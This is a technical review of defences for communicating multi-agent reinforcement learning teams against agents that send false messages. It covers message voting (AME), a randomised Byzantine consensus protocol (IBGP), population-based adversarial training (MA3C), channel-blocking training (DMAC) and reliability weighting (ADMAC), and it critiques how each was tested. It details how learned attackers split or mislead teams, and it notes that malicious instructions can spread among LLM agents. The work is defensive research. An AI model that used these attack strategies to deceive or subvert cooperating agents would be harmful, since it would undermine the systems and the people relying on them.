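Sun and colleagues tested AME with k = 2 against one, two and three false senders, averaging over five random seeds. They compared it with plain training and with adversarial training, in which the agent and a learned attacker take turns training. In teams of nine or ten, the honest-majority condition holds for one and two false senders. It fails with three, because 10 of 28 pairs of messages are honest in a team of nine, and 15 of 36 in a team of ten.

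- In FoodCollector, the nine agents look for their food while avoiding poison, which costs 1 point per collision. An agent that spots a teammate's food reports its own position and its distance from the food. Sun and colleagues tested both discrete moves and continuous acceleration.
- In InventoryManager, 300 buyers each request a product from a random distributor at every step. The ten distributors adjust their stock and pay a penalty for any mismatch with demand. An episode lasts 50 steps.
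- In the image task, nine agents each see a patch of 5 × 5 pixels from a handwritten digit of 28 × 28. They move for five steps, exchange learned messages of 32 numbers, and then classify the digit together.

The random messages in FoodCollector contain only 1s and −1s, the two ends of the permitted range. The swap attack in InventoryManager reports the most requested product as the least requested, and vice versa. The adaptive attackers in both tasks learned with PPO. In FoodCollector, they trained for 2 million steps with the same settings as the team.

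The attacks targeted a single victim, and the scores are that victim's own rewards. This makes the test harsher than one scored by the team average. Agents in FoodCollector affect one another's rewards only through messages, so an attack that lowers one victim's reward by 45 points lowers the average of the nine agents by only 5.

The plain and adversarially trained agents lost a lot of reward under attack. Against strong adaptive attackers, they sometimes did worse than agents trained without any communication. AME earned about the same reward with one or two false senders as with none. With three, it still earned much more than both alternatives, although the guarantee no longer applied. In FoodCollector with discrete moves, AME also improved the robustness of a team trained with QMIX, a different learning algorithm.

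Sun and colleagues plot these rewards but do not print the values. A robustness ratio would mean little in FoodCollector and InventoryManager anyway, because the rewards are negative. The comparison with non-communicating agents is more informative there.

Adversarial training did no better than plain training here. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents find it hard to adapt when several messages change drastically and they don't know which senders are false. In InventoryManager, the researchers also trained agents against a fixed set of false senders to save time, so a fuller training scheme might have done better.

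Sun and colleagues treat the learned attack as the worst case, although PPO may not have found the strongest attack. They also don't report how often the vote in discrete FoodCollector reached the 14 needed for the certificate. The good results with two false senders are consistent with the theorem, but it is unclear how much of that performance the theorem guarantees.

The image task is the clearest case of AME working for reasons the proof doesn't cover. With six of the eight messages random, the plain team's performance fell a lot and AME's stayed high. Only one of the 28 pairs of messages is fully honest then, so a coordinated attacker could have controlled the vote. The random messages weren't coordinated, and their effects on the vote presumably scattered or cancelled out. In this task, too, random changes to only a few messages did little damage to the plain team, while learned attacks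 misled it badly.

### The price in information

In a team of nine, an agent with k = 2 trains on two of the eight messages it receives. In testing, it votes over all 28 pairs, so every message has some influence, but the policy never combines more than two at once. If locating the food required three reports together, voting over pairs could not replace a policy that takes all three as input.

Sun and colleagues varied k with two false senders and found that a larger k generally raised the clean reward but made the agents easier to mislead. In a team of nine, k = 8 gives only one subset, so AME becomes an ordinary, undefended policy. They recommend the largest k that leaves an honest majority, or a smaller one if robustness matters more than clean performance. Values of k above 2 broke the condition for the continuous guarantee, but the agents were still more robust than those with plain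 or adversarial training.

To save computation, the agent can also vote over D pairs drawn at random at each step instead of all 28. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. For continuous actions with two false senders, this probability is at least 0.74 for D = 21 and 0.54 for D = 1, where it is the chance of drawing an honest pair. These probabilities are for one step. If the draws are independent, even a probability of 0.86, for D = 25, leaves practically no chance of an honest majority at every one of 200 steps. Sun and colleagues criticise Levine and Feizi's method because its guarantee weakens over time in this way, and the sampled version of AME has the same problem.

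Sampling fewer pairs still worked fairly well in practice. Reward under attack declined as D fell, but a FoodCollector agent that used a single random pair did much better than a plain agent under the same attack. An agent with one pair holds no vote, but on average it reads no false message at 15 of every 28 steps, whereas the plain agent reads both false messages at every step. Some of AME's robustness in these tests therefore probably comes from reading fewer messages rather than from voting.

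Sun and colleagues propose recovering some of the lost information by removing suspicious messages before the vote. To find these messages, they run a policy with k = 1 on each message separately and measure how far the resulting action is from the median action. In a test with two hacked agents and six honest ones over 20 episodes, the hacked agents' messages led to larger deviations.

In a team of 30 with three false senders, 5 is the largest k for which most subsets of k messages are honest. Removing one false message raises it to 8. But the detector isn't guaranteed to be right. If it removes an honest message and the designer still uses k = 8, only 35% of the subsets are honest and the certificate for continuous actions no longer holds.

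## A consensus protocol with a proof, and its test against newly trained attackers

AME makes each agent's decision hard to corrupt but does not ensure that the agents' decisions match. In the hunting game, a predator that charges alone may die, so an attacker only has to make the predators disagree. Computer scientists have studied this danger since the 1980s as the Byzantine Generals Problem, which Mao and colleagues adapt to teams that learn.

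### The Byzantine Generals Problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors, who can send different messages to different generals. In the basic version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
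- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 obeys his own order to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

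Lamport and colleagues extend this argument to larger armies. No method can cope with m traitors among fewer than 3m + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. Four generals can cope with one traitor among them if each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. More traitors require more layers of relaying, and with seven generals and two traitors, a single order takes 156 messages.

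The limit applies when senders fully control what their messages contain. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, a traitor cannot misreport what another general wrote, and the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. Lamport and colleagues show that without signatures, the limit holds even if the generals need only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

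### Agreement among enough agents

Mao and colleagues relax the goal differently, by reducing the number of agents that have to agree. If three predators can catch the prey, the rest of the team can do something else. Their Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem (IBGP) has n honest agents, t attackers and a threshold k, which is the number of agents the joint action needs. Each honest agent starts with a proposal, 1 if it wants to take the joint action and 0 if not. Only agents that proposed the action may take it. A solution must meet two conditions under any attack:

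- Agreement: the number of honest agents that act is either 0 or at least k.
- Consistency: if all n honest agents propose the action, at least k of them take it.

The agents should avoid miscoordination, in which some agents act but fewer than k do. If at least k agents, but not all, propose, both going ahead and calling it off are acceptable.

Mao and colleagues show why the simplest approach fails, using an example with five honest agents, one attacker and k = 3. In this approach, each agent counts the proposals, including its own, and acts if the count reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 4, the attacker waits until three honest agents propose and sends a fourth proposal to only some of them, who then act without the others. A threshold of 5 fails in the same way when four honest agents propose. In general, a threshold of T is vulnerable whenever T − 1 honest agents propose, because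 one extra proposal can push a single agent over it.

### The protocol, round by round

The protocol repeats the count and hides which repetition is the last:

1. A shared source of randomness, which the attackers cannot influence, draws the number of rounds. No agent learns this number until the last round arrives.
2. Every agent sends its proposal to every other agent.
3. In each round, an agent that is still proposing counts the proposals it has received. If there are at least k + t, it proposes again. Otherwise it drops out for good.
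4. After the last round, an agent that is still proposing acts if it has received at least k proposals.

Let p(r) be the probability that the protocol lasts r rounds. The theorem is that, with at most t attackers, the probability of miscoordination is no greater than the largest p(r), whatever the attackers send. The proof has three cases, depending on how many honest agents propose.

Suppose Ana, Bo, Cem, Dee and Eli are honest predators, Mal is an attacker, and catching the prey takes three predators. With k = 3 and t = 1, an agent needs four proposals to stay in and three to charge at the end.

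- Only Ana and Bo propose. Each counts at most three proposals, including one from Mal, so both drop out in the first round and nobody charges.
- Ana, Bo, Cem and Dee propose. Each counts at least four proposals even if Mal sends none, so all four stay in and charge.
- Ana, Bo and Cem propose. Each counts three or four proposals, depending on what Mal sends.

Mal has influence only in the third case. If it sends nothing, all three predators drop out safely. If it sends all of them a proposal in every round, all three charge, which is enough to catch the prey. To do harm, Mal must send a proposal to Ana and Bo but not to Cem, who then drops out. If another round follows, Ana and Bo count at most three proposals and drop out too. If that was the last round, Ana and Bo need only three proposals to act. Mal supplies the third, so they charge without Cem.

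The split therefore works only in the last round, and Mal has to choose a round without knowing whether it is the last. Waiting doesn't improve its chances. If the protocol is equally likely to run for any number of rounds from one to five, an attacker that reaches round five knows it is the last, but the protocol runs that long only one time in five.

The same three cases apply to any k and t. The team is safe when fewer than k honest agents propose or when at least k + t do. In between, the attackers can cause a failure only by guessing correctly.

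### What the guarantee requires

Each additional possible length makes the last round harder to guess but also makes the protocol longer. Mao and colleagues allowed at most five rounds in their experiments, so the theorem guarantees at most an 80% chance of safety for each attempt at consensus. If the number of proposers is in the vulnerable range for five attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could reach 67%.

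The following table assumes that every length from 1 to the maximum is equally likely. The message counts are for 22 agents that each send one bit to all the others in every broadcast, including the initial one.

| Maximum rounds | Guaranteed safety per attempt | Average number of broadcasts | Average number of one-bit messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 1,848 |
| 20 | 95% | 11.5 | 5,313 |
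| 100 | 99% | 51.5 | 23,793 |

Mao and colleagues argue that the rounds will not slow a system down, because each involves only single bits and simple counting. That seems reasonable for five rounds in a simulator. But the rounds must run one after another, so 50 rounds on a slow radio link could take longer than the prey stays in place.

The guarantee also fails completely if there are more attackers than the designer assumed. Suppose a second attacker joins Mal while the thresholds stay at four and three. If Ana and Bo propose, each now counts four proposals in every round, so both charge at the end and the attackers no longer need to guess which round is last.

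Designers can raise the thresholds as a precaution, but the honest agents must be able to reach k + t proposals on their own, so n must be at least k + t. Mao and colleagues state that their IBGP protocol can tolerate up to 50% malicious agents, compared with 33% for classical protocols, but that holds only when k is small. In a team of 20 including attackers, classical protocols tolerate six attackers. IBGP tolerates eight if the task needs four agents, but only five if it needs ten.

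Finally, every honest agent must be able to reach every other one, and all must receive the same random signal at the same time. Mao and colleagues take the idea of shared randomness from Michael Rabin's work on randomised Byzantine agreement. An attacker that could predict or falsify this signal would know when to split the team.

### How the protocol fits into a learned policy

The agents use the protocol only to decide whether to take a joint action, and they learn the rest of their behavior. In the hunt, a predator's network chooses at each step between ordinary moves and an extra action, "propose to catch". If it picks the extra action, the predator's initial proposal is 1, and the protocol runs before the game continues. Predators that reach agreement catch the prey, and those that drop out do nothing for that step. The team learns by Q-learning, as it would without the protocol.

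Training this way probably makes the team more robust than the theorem alone implies. Without attackers, a proposal by exactly k predators always fails, because the protocol requires k + t votes. Only proposals backed by at least k + t predators earn a reward, so the team learns to gather that many, and no attacker can interfere with a group of that size. However, a failed proposal wastes only one step, so agents may still propose with too few teammates nearby and let an attacker interfere.

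The protocol therefore also prevents hunts that k predators could have managed, with or without an attacker. Losing these hunts lowers the clean score, but the robustness ratio does not reflect the loss.

Mao and colleagues also apply the protocol to a network of sensors that track a moving target, and use a counterexample to show what goes wrong without it. In the counterexample, the sensors form a line, and those that detect the target pass its new position along. One attacker in the line sends false positions and can block the true one, so different parts of the network end up with different estimates of the target's position.

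In the version with consensus, a sensor first rounds its reading so that noise does not cause disagreement. It then proposes the new position to its neighbours using the protocol with k = 1 and t = 1, so a position needs two proposals to pass and a lone attacker cannot get a false one accepted. Sensors that update their belief repeat the process with their own neighbours. Mao and colleagues prove that this works if each neighbourhood has more than three sensors and at most one attacker, and if at least two adjacent sensors see the target. In their simulation, the sensors' beliefs followed the true position and differed little. But the protocol decides only yes-or-no questions, and Mao and colleagues leave agreement on which position is under discussion to classical Byzantine protocols, so the classical limit presumably applies to that part.

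### The zero-shot test

The main experiment is a zero-shot test because the attackers start training only after the team has stopped learning. The attackers control messages but not movements.

The eight settings are based on four games. In the hunts, the prey stands still, which makes coordination easier for the team to learn. In Hallway, agents must reach a destination at the same moment. The other two games are StarCraft battles. In one, exploding units called Banelings must hit an enemy together before it heals. In the other, Zealots, which fight at close range, must attack a long-range enemy in pairs before it kills them one by one.

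| Setting | Honest agents (n) | Agents needed (k) | Attackers (t) | Team's training steps | Attackers' training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hunt, one prey | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Small hunt, two prey | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Large hunt, four prey | 20 | 2 | 2 | 8 million | 4 million |
| Large hunt, one prey | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 million | 4 million |
| Small hallway | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
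| Large hallway | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Banelings | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Zealots | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 million | 4 million |

Mao and colleagues compared the protocol with AME, ADMAC and recursive training. AME votes over subsets of messages. ADMAC, from *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), is designed to reduce the influence of unreliable messages. Recursive training alternates between training the attackers against the current team and training the team against those attackers. Each turn lasted between 3 and 10 million steps.

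The table gives the robustness ratios as percentages, with standard deviations. A dash means that the method failed to converge in training.

| Setting | IBGP protocol | AME | ADMAC | Recursive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hunt, one prey | 96.1 ± 5.4 | 62.4 ± 20.4 | 25.6 ± 13.2 | 0 |
| Small hunt, two prey | 97.9 ± 2.9 | 42.6 ± 13.0 | 14.0 ± 7.7 | 3.7 ± 3.5 |
| Large hunt, four prey | 100.0 ± 0 | 79.3 ± 12.1 | – | 0 |
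| Large hunt, one prey | 100.0 ± 0 | 100.0 ± 0 | 54.1 ± 20.3 | 16.5 ± 16.4 |
| Small hallway | 96.7 ± 4.7 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 6.4 ± 4.8 | 0 |
| Large hallway | 100.0 ± 0 | 13.1 ± 7.2 | 7.4 ± 10.4 | – |
| Banelings | 98.4 ± 2.2 | 92.9 ± 4.7 | 64.5 ± 13.6 | 20.4 ± 6.4 |
| Zealots | 51.5 ± 2.6 | – | – | 6.2 ± 0.8 |

The protocol kept at least 96% of the team's performance in seven settings. It did poorly only in the zealot battle, which Mao and colleagues designed to make waiting dangerous. The theorem may explain why. Since k + t = 3, all three zealots must propose for the attack to be safe from interference. Once one dies, an attacker can split the two survivors, and a zealot that attacks alone is likely to die too.

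Clean and attacked scores appear only as learning curves, and only for four of the settings. The experiments did not test the claim that the protocol tolerates more attackers than classical methods. Attackers never made up more than a quarter of the agents, and their number always matched the protocol's setting for t.

### How to read the learning curves

Each graph plots the team's performance, with the training phase in blue and the testing phase in orange. The blue part is an ordinary learning curve, so a rising line means the team is improving. In the orange part, the team no longer learns while the attackers train, so a falling line means the attackers are learning to make the team fail.

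Comparing the end of the blue line with the end of the orange line gives the robustness ratio. If performance drops as soon as the orange line begins, even untrained attackers can do damage. If the line is still falling at the right-hand edge, training the attackers for longer would probably have done more damage, which would make the ratio too high.

The protocol's lines stay roughly level across the change of phase, while those for recursive training collapse and AME's hold up only in some settings. A level line alone is weak evidence of robustness, but the theorem makes robustness the likely explanation here, provided that the team usually proposes with at least k + t agents.

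### Was the comparison fair?

The attackers trained for different lengths of time against each method. Against AME they always had 5 million steps. In the large hallway, that was ten times as many as they had against the protocol, so the scores of 13.1% and 100% come from very different attacks. Mao and colleagues say they chose the training lengths based on when learning converged. But a flat learning curve looks converged from the start, even if the attackers would have found a weakness with more training.

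They also had to write their own version of AME, since the published code handled only continuous actions. In the large hallway, their version voted over subsets of four messages. If each agent receives 11 messages, two of them false, only 126 of the 330 subsets contain no false messages. This setup therefore did not meet AME's conditions, although subsets of three would have.

In the small hallway, AME met its conditions but kept only 6.3% of its performance. This is consistent with its theorem, which guarantees only that the return won't fall below the worst the policy could earn with honest messages. That worst return can be zero in a task where all agents must arrive together. Mao and colleagues suspect that attackers exploited cases where several actions could win the vote. AME also holds only one vote per decision, so an attacker can change some agents' actions without changing others',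 as in the example with a single count.

Mao and colleagues took recursive training from Xue and colleagues, but their version is a weak substitute for the full method. They left out the message filter because they considered its assumption of small disturbances impractical. They also describe only alternating training, whereas Xue and colleagues keep all earlier attackers and train against a mixture of them. The low scores show that a team trained to beat its latest attacker can be helpless against the next one, but not how the full defence would have performed.

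The protocol differs from the other methods in several ways at once: its messages are single bits with a fixed meaning, the team learns to gather extra agents, and the count repeats for an unknown number of rounds. A more informative comparison, missing here, would use a team with the same proposals but a single count at k + t, which would share the first two features. If that team scored nearly as well, the repeated rounds would explain little of the result.

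### Which tasks suit the protocol

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol works only when agents have a specific target to agree on. It also requires that doing nothing be safe, as the zealots' result illustrates. A predator that stays put loses a step, but a car that stops in a junction may cause a crash. Agents also cannot use the protocol to check whether a report is true. If predators relied on teammates for the prey's location, false reports could still lead them to the wrong place.

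When there are several targets, the protocol runs separately for each, and the attackers can use all their votes in every run. Mao and colleagues propose an extra round that shuffles the messages so that attackers cannot aim specific lies at specific agents. They prove a bound on the number of targets where the protocol can still fail, but the bound is useful only when there are many targets. In the hunt with four prey at the usual threshold, it allows failures at three.

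Requiring k + t votes can also be expensive. In a test with six honest agents, k = 4 and two attackers, Mao and colleagues compared the full margin of two extra votes with no margin at all. The attackers sent proposals at random, with a fixed probability. The scores are average rewards per step:

| Probability that an attacker proposes | No margin | One extra vote | Two extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
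| 0 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 | −0.068 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| 1 | −0.191 | −0.087 | 0.052 |

(The paper does not spell out what the probability refers to. This reading fits the numbers, because two attackers that always propose exactly cancel a margin of two votes, and the score is then the same as with silent attackers and no margin.)

With the full margin, all six honest agents have to propose before they can be sure of acting. If the attackers stay silent, that happens so rarely that the team earns nothing, while a team without a margin does best. The full margin helps only against attackers that propose nearly all the time. In a second test, apparently hunts on a larger map, the score with silent attackers was 0.460 without a margin and 0.162 with two extra votes. A team that rarely meets attackers might therefore do better with a smaller margin. Mao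 and colleagues prove that a smaller margin is safe with high probability if no agent ever receives more false proposals than the margin covers, but a designer can seldom be sure that this condition holds.

### Later work

Mao and colleagues presented another version of the paper, with much the same claims, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in August 2025. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the experiments or published a reply to them. Related research has mostly moved to teams of language models, where several of the protocol's assumptions are harder to meet.

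The protocol assumes that the number of attackers is fixed and known. *SoK*, a survey by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) that cites the protocol, covers systems in which agents can join or create new agents while the system runs. Yang and colleagues point out that a claim to tolerate some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system controls who counts as a member. An attacker that could add three agents to a hunt configured for t = 1 would defeat the protocol without taking over any existing agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the share of compromised agents can grow as malicious instructions spread from one agent to another.

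Mao and colleagues also suggest that language models could follow the protocol from simple instructions in their prompts, and that any agent that fails to do so would count as one of the t attackers. Honest agents' mistakes would then reduce the number of real attackers the protocol could tolerate. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) gives some reason for concern. Groups of language models often failed to reach a valid agreement within the allowed rounds even when none was malicious, and larger groups did worse. When one to four malicious agents joined eight honest ones, the groups usually failed to agree and rarely settled on a corrupted value. But the honest agents all ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and they had to negotiate a value, which should be harder than following fixed counting rules.

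The protocol's requirement that every agent be able to reach every other may be easier to relax. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts an older family of consensus algorithms to language models that can communicate with only some of their teammates. It limits the influence of malicious agents by placing conditions on the network's shape. Each receiver also judges for itself how much to trust a message, so a malicious agent cannot gain influence by claiming to be certain.

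## Trials of learned defences against attackers they did not train with

The consensus protocol works only where a designer can fix in advance what the messages mean. Teams with richer or learned messages need other defences, and most of these have no formal proof, so the evidence for them comes from trials. One approach is to train the team with attackers present, hoping it will also cope with attackers it hasn't met. Another is to let each agent judge messages as they arrive. In both cases, a good result is stronger evidence of zero-shot robustness when the test attacks differ more from the training attacks.

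### How a team overfits to one attacker

A team overfits when it learns the habits of its training attacker, like the agent that does the opposite of whatever its lying messenger tells it. It can then do worse than a team trained without an attacker. For example, if the training attacker always reports the prey three squares too far east, the team may learn to correct for this by moving each reported position three squares west. If the next attacker reports the prey three squares too far west, the correction puts the team six squares off, twice the error of a team that takes the report at face value.

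The clearest evidence comes from attacks on actions, not messages. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, study teams in which an adversary takes over one agent and chooses what it does. They took three earlier methods, each of which trains a team alongside its own adversaries, and set every team against the adversaries from all three. The table gives win rates in a StarCraft battle with five agents, and includes Kazari and Dán's own method, BATPAL:

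| Training method | No adversary | EIR-MAPPO's adversary | Generalised Maxmin's adversary | RAP's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIR-MAPPO | 96% | 20% | 15% | 19% |
| Generalised Maxmin | 98% | 4% | 64% | 1% |
| RAP | 94% | 17% | 47% | 58% |
| BATPAL | 98% | 38% | 50% | 51% |

The Generalised Maxmin team kept 65% of its clean win rate against the adversary it trained with, but 1% against RAP's. Testing against the familiar adversary alone would have made the team look fairly robust. The effect varies between teams and tasks. EIR-MAPPO's team did badly against all three adversaries, including its own. In a battle with ten agents, the Generalised Maxmin team still won 49% of the time against RAP's adversary, compared with 92% against its own.

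To try to prevent overfitting, BATPAL sorts adversaries by how much they harm a fixed reference team. If that team's return is 100 without an adversary and 20 with the worst one, an adversary that reduces it to 60 has a severity of (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. Kazari and Dán divide the scale into four bands and train the team against the most harmful adversary they can find in each. The agents also learn to estimate which teammate is compromised and how severe the attack is. BATPAL won between 52% and 72% of the time against three adversaries that none of the teams had encountered, while the three earlier methods won between 12% and 74%.

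Variety alone does not explain this result. When Kazari and Dán trained a team against four different adversaries that stayed fixed, its win rates against two of the three unfamiliar adversaries were 42% and 14%, compared with BATPAL's 72% and 52%. Fixed adversaries cannot look for new weaknesses as the team improves, so the team presumably learned to beat those four and little else. Training against fixed adversaries should have the same limitation when they send false messages, since the explanation doesn't depend on whether the adversary acts or communicates.

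### A changing population of message attackers

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes MA3C, a defence that applies a similar idea to messages. MA3C trains the team against a population of 20 attackers that changes throughout training. Each attacker can alter every message at every step, within a size limit.

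A team of N agents has N(N − 1) channels, or 110 for a team of 11, which is a lot for one network to control at once. Yuan and colleagues therefore split each attacker into N parts. Part i sees what agent i sees and alters the messages that agent i sends, with a separate change for each receiver. All the parts share one reward, the negative of the team's. In two tasks, attackers of this type did more damage than a single network that controlled all the channels, after the same 500,000 samples of training. (A single controller could in principle do anything the separate parts can, but it is harder to train.)

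The population and the team take turns learning:

1. Pick a quarter of the attackers and train a new version of each against the current team.
2. Compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the population. If the two differ enough, add the new one and drop the oldest attacker. Otherwise, keep whichever of the two does more harm.
3. Repeat these steps ten times.
4. Train the team, drawing an attacker at random for each episode, then return to step 1.

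Yuan and colleagues judge the similarity of attackers by how the team behaves under attack, not by the altered messages. A neural network summarises ten episodes under each attacker as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how much the attackers differ. In a StarCraft battle, one attacker learned to fake the enemy's location, which sent two fighters to the wrong place. Another made a fighter wander off and leave its partner to fight alone.

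For the test, they trained a fresh population in the same way. The table shows success rates without attackers and then with them:

| Task | Trained on honest messages | Trained with random noise | Trained with one attacker | MA3C | MA3C's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hallways | 1.00, 0.09 | 1.00, 0.61 | 0.52, 0.63 | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Three hallways | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.13 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.97, 0.98 | 1.01 |
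| StarCraft, scout and two fighters | 0.81, 0.26 | 0.88, 0.51 | 0.84, 0.28 | 0.86, 0.67 | 0.78 |
| StarCraft, scout and ten Banelings | 0.63, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.62, 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gold search, four regions | 0.88, 0.38 | 0.88, 0.41 | 0.86, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Gold search, nine regions | 0.82, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.93 |

In the hallway tasks, as before, agents must arrive together. In the gold searches, three agents must gather at a spot that one of them can see at the start.

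The battle with two fighters gives the best evidence of overfitting to message attackers. The team trained with one attacker won 28% of the time against new attackers, hardly more than the 26% of a team trained without one, even though Yuan and colleagues had strengthened the method by keeping old versions of the attacker and training against all of them. Training with one attacker also reduced clean performance in the hallways, where standard deviations close to 0.5 suggest that some of the five training runs learned the task and others failed almost completely.

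The gold searches don't show this pattern. Training with one attacker gave the same scores under attack as MA3C, with identical standard deviations, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. A version of MA3C that didn't check whether attackers differed scored 0.68 and 0.71, worse than training with one attacker. The case for training with a population of attackers is therefore weaker than Yuan and colleagues suggest, at least in these tasks. The battle with ten Banelings is a weak test of all the defences, because the undefended team kept 90% of its clean win rate.

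This is the mildest degree of zero-shot testing for MA3C, because the test attackers, though new, came from the same procedure as its training attackers and had the same size limit. They were an unfamiliar kind of attacker for the team that trained with random noise, and the team that trained on honest messages had never faced any attack. The paper doesn't specify which team the test attackers trained against, so they may not have learned to exploit MA3C's weaknesses.

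The attacked scores are also averages over 20 attackers, four from each of five stages of training, so weak early attackers count as much as strong late ones. Suppose 16 attackers leave a win rate of 0.90 unchanged and four cut it to 0.10. The average win rate is then 0.74, a ratio of 0.82, but the ratio for the four strongest attackers is only 0.11. In the three hallways, MA3C's success rate was lower under random noise (0.79) than under the trained attackers (0.98). If the 0.79 is accurate (its standard deviation was 0.18), the worst-case ratio there is at most about 0.81, compared with 1.01 for the trained attackers.

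Yuan and colleagues also tested MA3C on larger changes than it was trained on. In the battle with two fighters, the size limit was 10 in training and ranged from 5 to 80 in the test. Every method did worse as the limit rose, but MA3C kept the highest win rate throughout. This is a somewhat harder test, though the attackers still came from the procedure used in training. In a separate experiment with much larger changes, the team kept learning under attack, so the results measure how fast it adapts, not its zero-shot robustness.

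MA3C beat AME, the voting defence, by a wide margin in most of these tasks, but the comparison doesn't test AME's guarantee, because each agent in a team of three receives only two messages and a single false one removes the honest majority. Training MA3C in the smaller gold search took just over five days, about 13 times as long as training a team without a defence. A population of five seemed to work about as well as one of 20 in that task.

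### Training with missing messages

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* presents DMAC, in which the training adversary blocks channels rather than sending false messages. This teaches the team not to depend on any one channel. The idea came from observing that learned communication tends to concentrate in a few channels. In teams using T2MAC, for instance, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic.

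The adversary has one small decision-maker for each pair of agents, 36 in a team of nine. At every step, each decision-maker chooses whether to close the channel between its two agents, based on what they observe and a summary of their neighbours that gives nearer ones more weight. The adversary's reward is one divided by a weighted sum of the team's reward and the number of closed channels. This reward is highest when a few closures do a lot of damage, so the adversary is trained to find the channels that matter. The formula works as intended only while the sum is positive, so tasks that consist of penalties presumably need a different scale. The team's communication policy then trains again with the adversary's chosen channels closed.

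After this retraining, the team faced random messages and an attacker that had learned by reinforcement learning which false messages to send. Against the trained attacker, DMAC helped T2MAC about as much in the other three tasks as it had in StarCraft:

| Task | T2MAC, clean | T2MAC, trained attacker | Ratio | With DMAC, clean | With DMAC, trained attacker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
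| Navigation, 7 agents | 87.4% | 30.1% | 0.34 | 89.5% | 62.7% | 0.70 |
| Traffic Junction, 10 cars | 91.7% | 45.8% | 0.50 | 93.8% | 70.4% | 0.75 |
| Hunt, 8 predators | 88.6% | 37.9% | 0.43 | 90.7% | 66.3% | 0.73 |

With I2C, another communication method, the ratios rose from 0.29–0.44 to 0.71–0.74. Against random messages, teams with DMAC kept 77% to 84% of their clean win rate.

DMAC therefore passed a harder type of test than MA3C did, because it was trained with missing messages and tested with false ones. Some transfer makes sense, because an agent that draws on many channels loses less when one of them carries a false message. Similarly, extra honest vehicles diluted the false message in the experiments of Tu and colleagues. DMAC's training spread traffic more evenly in the hunt, where the busiest channel fell from 44.2 messages to 36.5 and the quietest rose from 8.5 to 15.5. But agents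 can easily recognise a missing message and not a false one, so closing channels gives them no practice at detecting false messages. That may be why a quarter or more of the performance was still lost.

The main text doesn't state whether each defended team faced an attacker trained specifically against it. This matters for DMAC because the retrained team relies on different channels from the original T2MAC team. An attacker trained on the original team would target the channels that team relied on, so some of the improvement could come from the attacker targeting the wrong channels. The trained attacker also wasn't always the strongest available. In Traffic Junction, random messages lowered the undefended T2MAC team's win rate to 43.6%, slightly below the 45.8% under the trained attacker.

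### Weighing messages by their reliability

Training against attackers changes how the whole team behaves. In ADMAC, an active defence by Yu and colleagues, the team first learns from honest messages, and a separate estimator then learns how much weight to give each message.

An ADMAC agent starts with a list of preferences b, one number for each action, based on what it has seen itself. Each message j adds its own list of preferences pⱼ, multiplied by a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1:

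v = b + Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ.

The agent chooses action k with probability e^v(k) / Σₐ e^v(a). Suppose it can go left or right, and its own preferences are (1, 0). An honest message adds (1, 0), and a false one adds (0, 4). If both messages have a weight of 1, v(left) is 2 and v(right) is 4, so the agent goes left only 12% of the time. If the honest message has a weight of 0.9 and the false one 0.1, the totals are 1.9 and 0.4, and the agent goes left 82% of the time. The estimator has to distinguish the messages fairly clearly, because raising the false message's weight to 0.5 makes the agent go left less than half the time.

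Yu and colleagues train the estimator on labelled examples. They run the trained team, replace a third of its messages with random ones and use gradients to alter another third so that the agent's best action becomes less likely. They label a message "reliable" if it favours the action that the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. A false message can therefore count as reliable and an honest one as unreliable.

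The tests used four other attacks. One added random noise to messages, and another generated ten random messages and sent the most harmful. The other two used gradients to compute the changes, one in a single large step and the other in five smaller steps. Each message had up to a 30% chance of being changed. Depending on the task, five agents had to find food, reach a stationary prey, or collect treasures that were invisible to the agents who could collect them.

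ADMAC had the best overall results, measured by how many steps the team needed to finish. Adversarial training also helped under strong attacks but made the team slightly slower without them, and AME was slow even when no messages were malicious. ADMAC's estimator was least accurate in the treasure task, with 79% recall and 76% precision, compared with 90% and 86% in the food task. Replacing it with a hypothetical estimator that was always right improved results further.

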